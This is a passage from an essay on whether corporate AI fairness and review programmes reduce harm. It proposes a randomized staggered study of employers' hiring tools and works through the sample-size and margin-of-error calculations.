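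Defenders reply that people can't repair a fault they have no time, skill or authority to look for. Somebody had to notice that medical spending was a poor measure of illness, and a company is more likely to discover such faults if it employs people to look for them. Some developers in the recent studies had made a habit of testing for fairness, especially where their employer supported it. The companies in the Gender Shades audit could hardly have released better versions within seven months without staff who knew how. Tkeshelashvili and Saade go further and recommend 39 measures, including compulsory training for everyone involved in supplying AI, which they expect to reduce legal risk and improve financial results. However, they based the list on historical cases, expert interviews and existing standards rather than on measured results.

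Both descriptions probably fit some companies. The difference seems to be whether the people who find a fault can do anything about it. Deng and colleagues recommend clear responsibility, dedicated staff and a route for raising concerns, and report that the few review boards that exist often lack clear authority. A director can check this fairly quickly by asking how many launches the company's review board delayed or changed last year, and why. If the board reviewed 60 systems and changed none, superficial reviews are a much more likely explanation than 60 excellent systems.

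The reviewed studies support the sceptics more than the defenders, since so many describe staff with too little time and influence. But most are based on interviews, and staff would give much the same accounts even if underfunded programmes still prevented a fair amount of harm. Finding out whether such programmes do so requires comparing actual results.

### A study that could separate the two views

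A trade association could recruit 60 employers that each use their own tool to rank applicants and all want help setting up a programme. It would randomly assign 20 to start now, 20 in six months and 20 in a year. Comparing the employers that have started with those still waiting would show what difference the programme makes. New laws, better models and a changing job market would affect both groups at the same time, so they wouldn't distort the comparison much.

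Before the draw, the researchers would write down which harms they will count. One could be the share of rejected applicants who were qualified, reported separately for each group. The researchers, not the employers, would have to measure it, or the careful employers would again look worse. Every six months they could give experienced outside supervisors 200 randomly chosen rejections from each employer. The supervisors wouldn't know how the tool had ranked the applicants or whether the employer had started the programme. They may have prejudices too, so the researchers could check their judgements by inviting some of the applicants to take a practical test.

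Suppose wrongful rejections fall from 12% to 9% among the employers that start first, and from 12% to 11% among those still waiting. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(9 − 12) − (11 − 12) = −2 percentage points

Complaints might triple at the first group of employers over the same period, because applicants there now know where to complain. Researchers who measured harm by counting complaints would conclude that the programme had increased it.

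Sixty employers may still be too few. Rejections at the same employer tend to resemble each other, so 200 from one place reveal less than 200 from different places. The usual correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of applications from each employer and ρ measures how alike they are. If ρ is 0.02, a plausible value, the divisor is about 5, and the 4,000 applications from the first 20 employers count as only about 800. With wrongful rejections at around 10%, the margin of error for a comparison with the 40 waiting employers is about 2.5 points, so the study could easily miss a 2-point effect. Doubling the applications from each employer would barely help. Tripling the number of employers to 180 would cut the margin to about 1.5 points, and adjusting for each employer's earlier results would narrow it further. At ten minutes an application, the larger study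 would need 6,000 hours of reading every six months, which may be one reason why nobody seems to have done it.

To check whether the programmes improve companies' ability to find and fix faults or only add paperwork, the researchers would also record each company's completed documents, faults found, days until a repair, and launches delayed or changed. They could plant the same few faults in every company's test data and see which companies find them. Sceptics would expect only the number of documents to rise, while defenders would expect staff to find more faults at first, repair them faster, and wrongly reject fewer people later. The association could also give reviewers at a randomly chosen half of the companies the power to stop a launch, which would test directly whether that authority matters.

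Employers that volunteer for such a study are probably more motivated than most, so the effect at other employers could be smaller. Some will refuse because an applicant's lawyer could ask for the results. Public audits avoid this problem because they don't need the companies' cooperation. Researchers could test 40 hiring tools, send every vendor its results privately, and publicly name a randomly chosen half. A second test six months later would show how much publicity adds to private notice, which the Gender Shades follow-up could not show. The researchers would then have to name the other vendors too, because employers would still be buying their tools.
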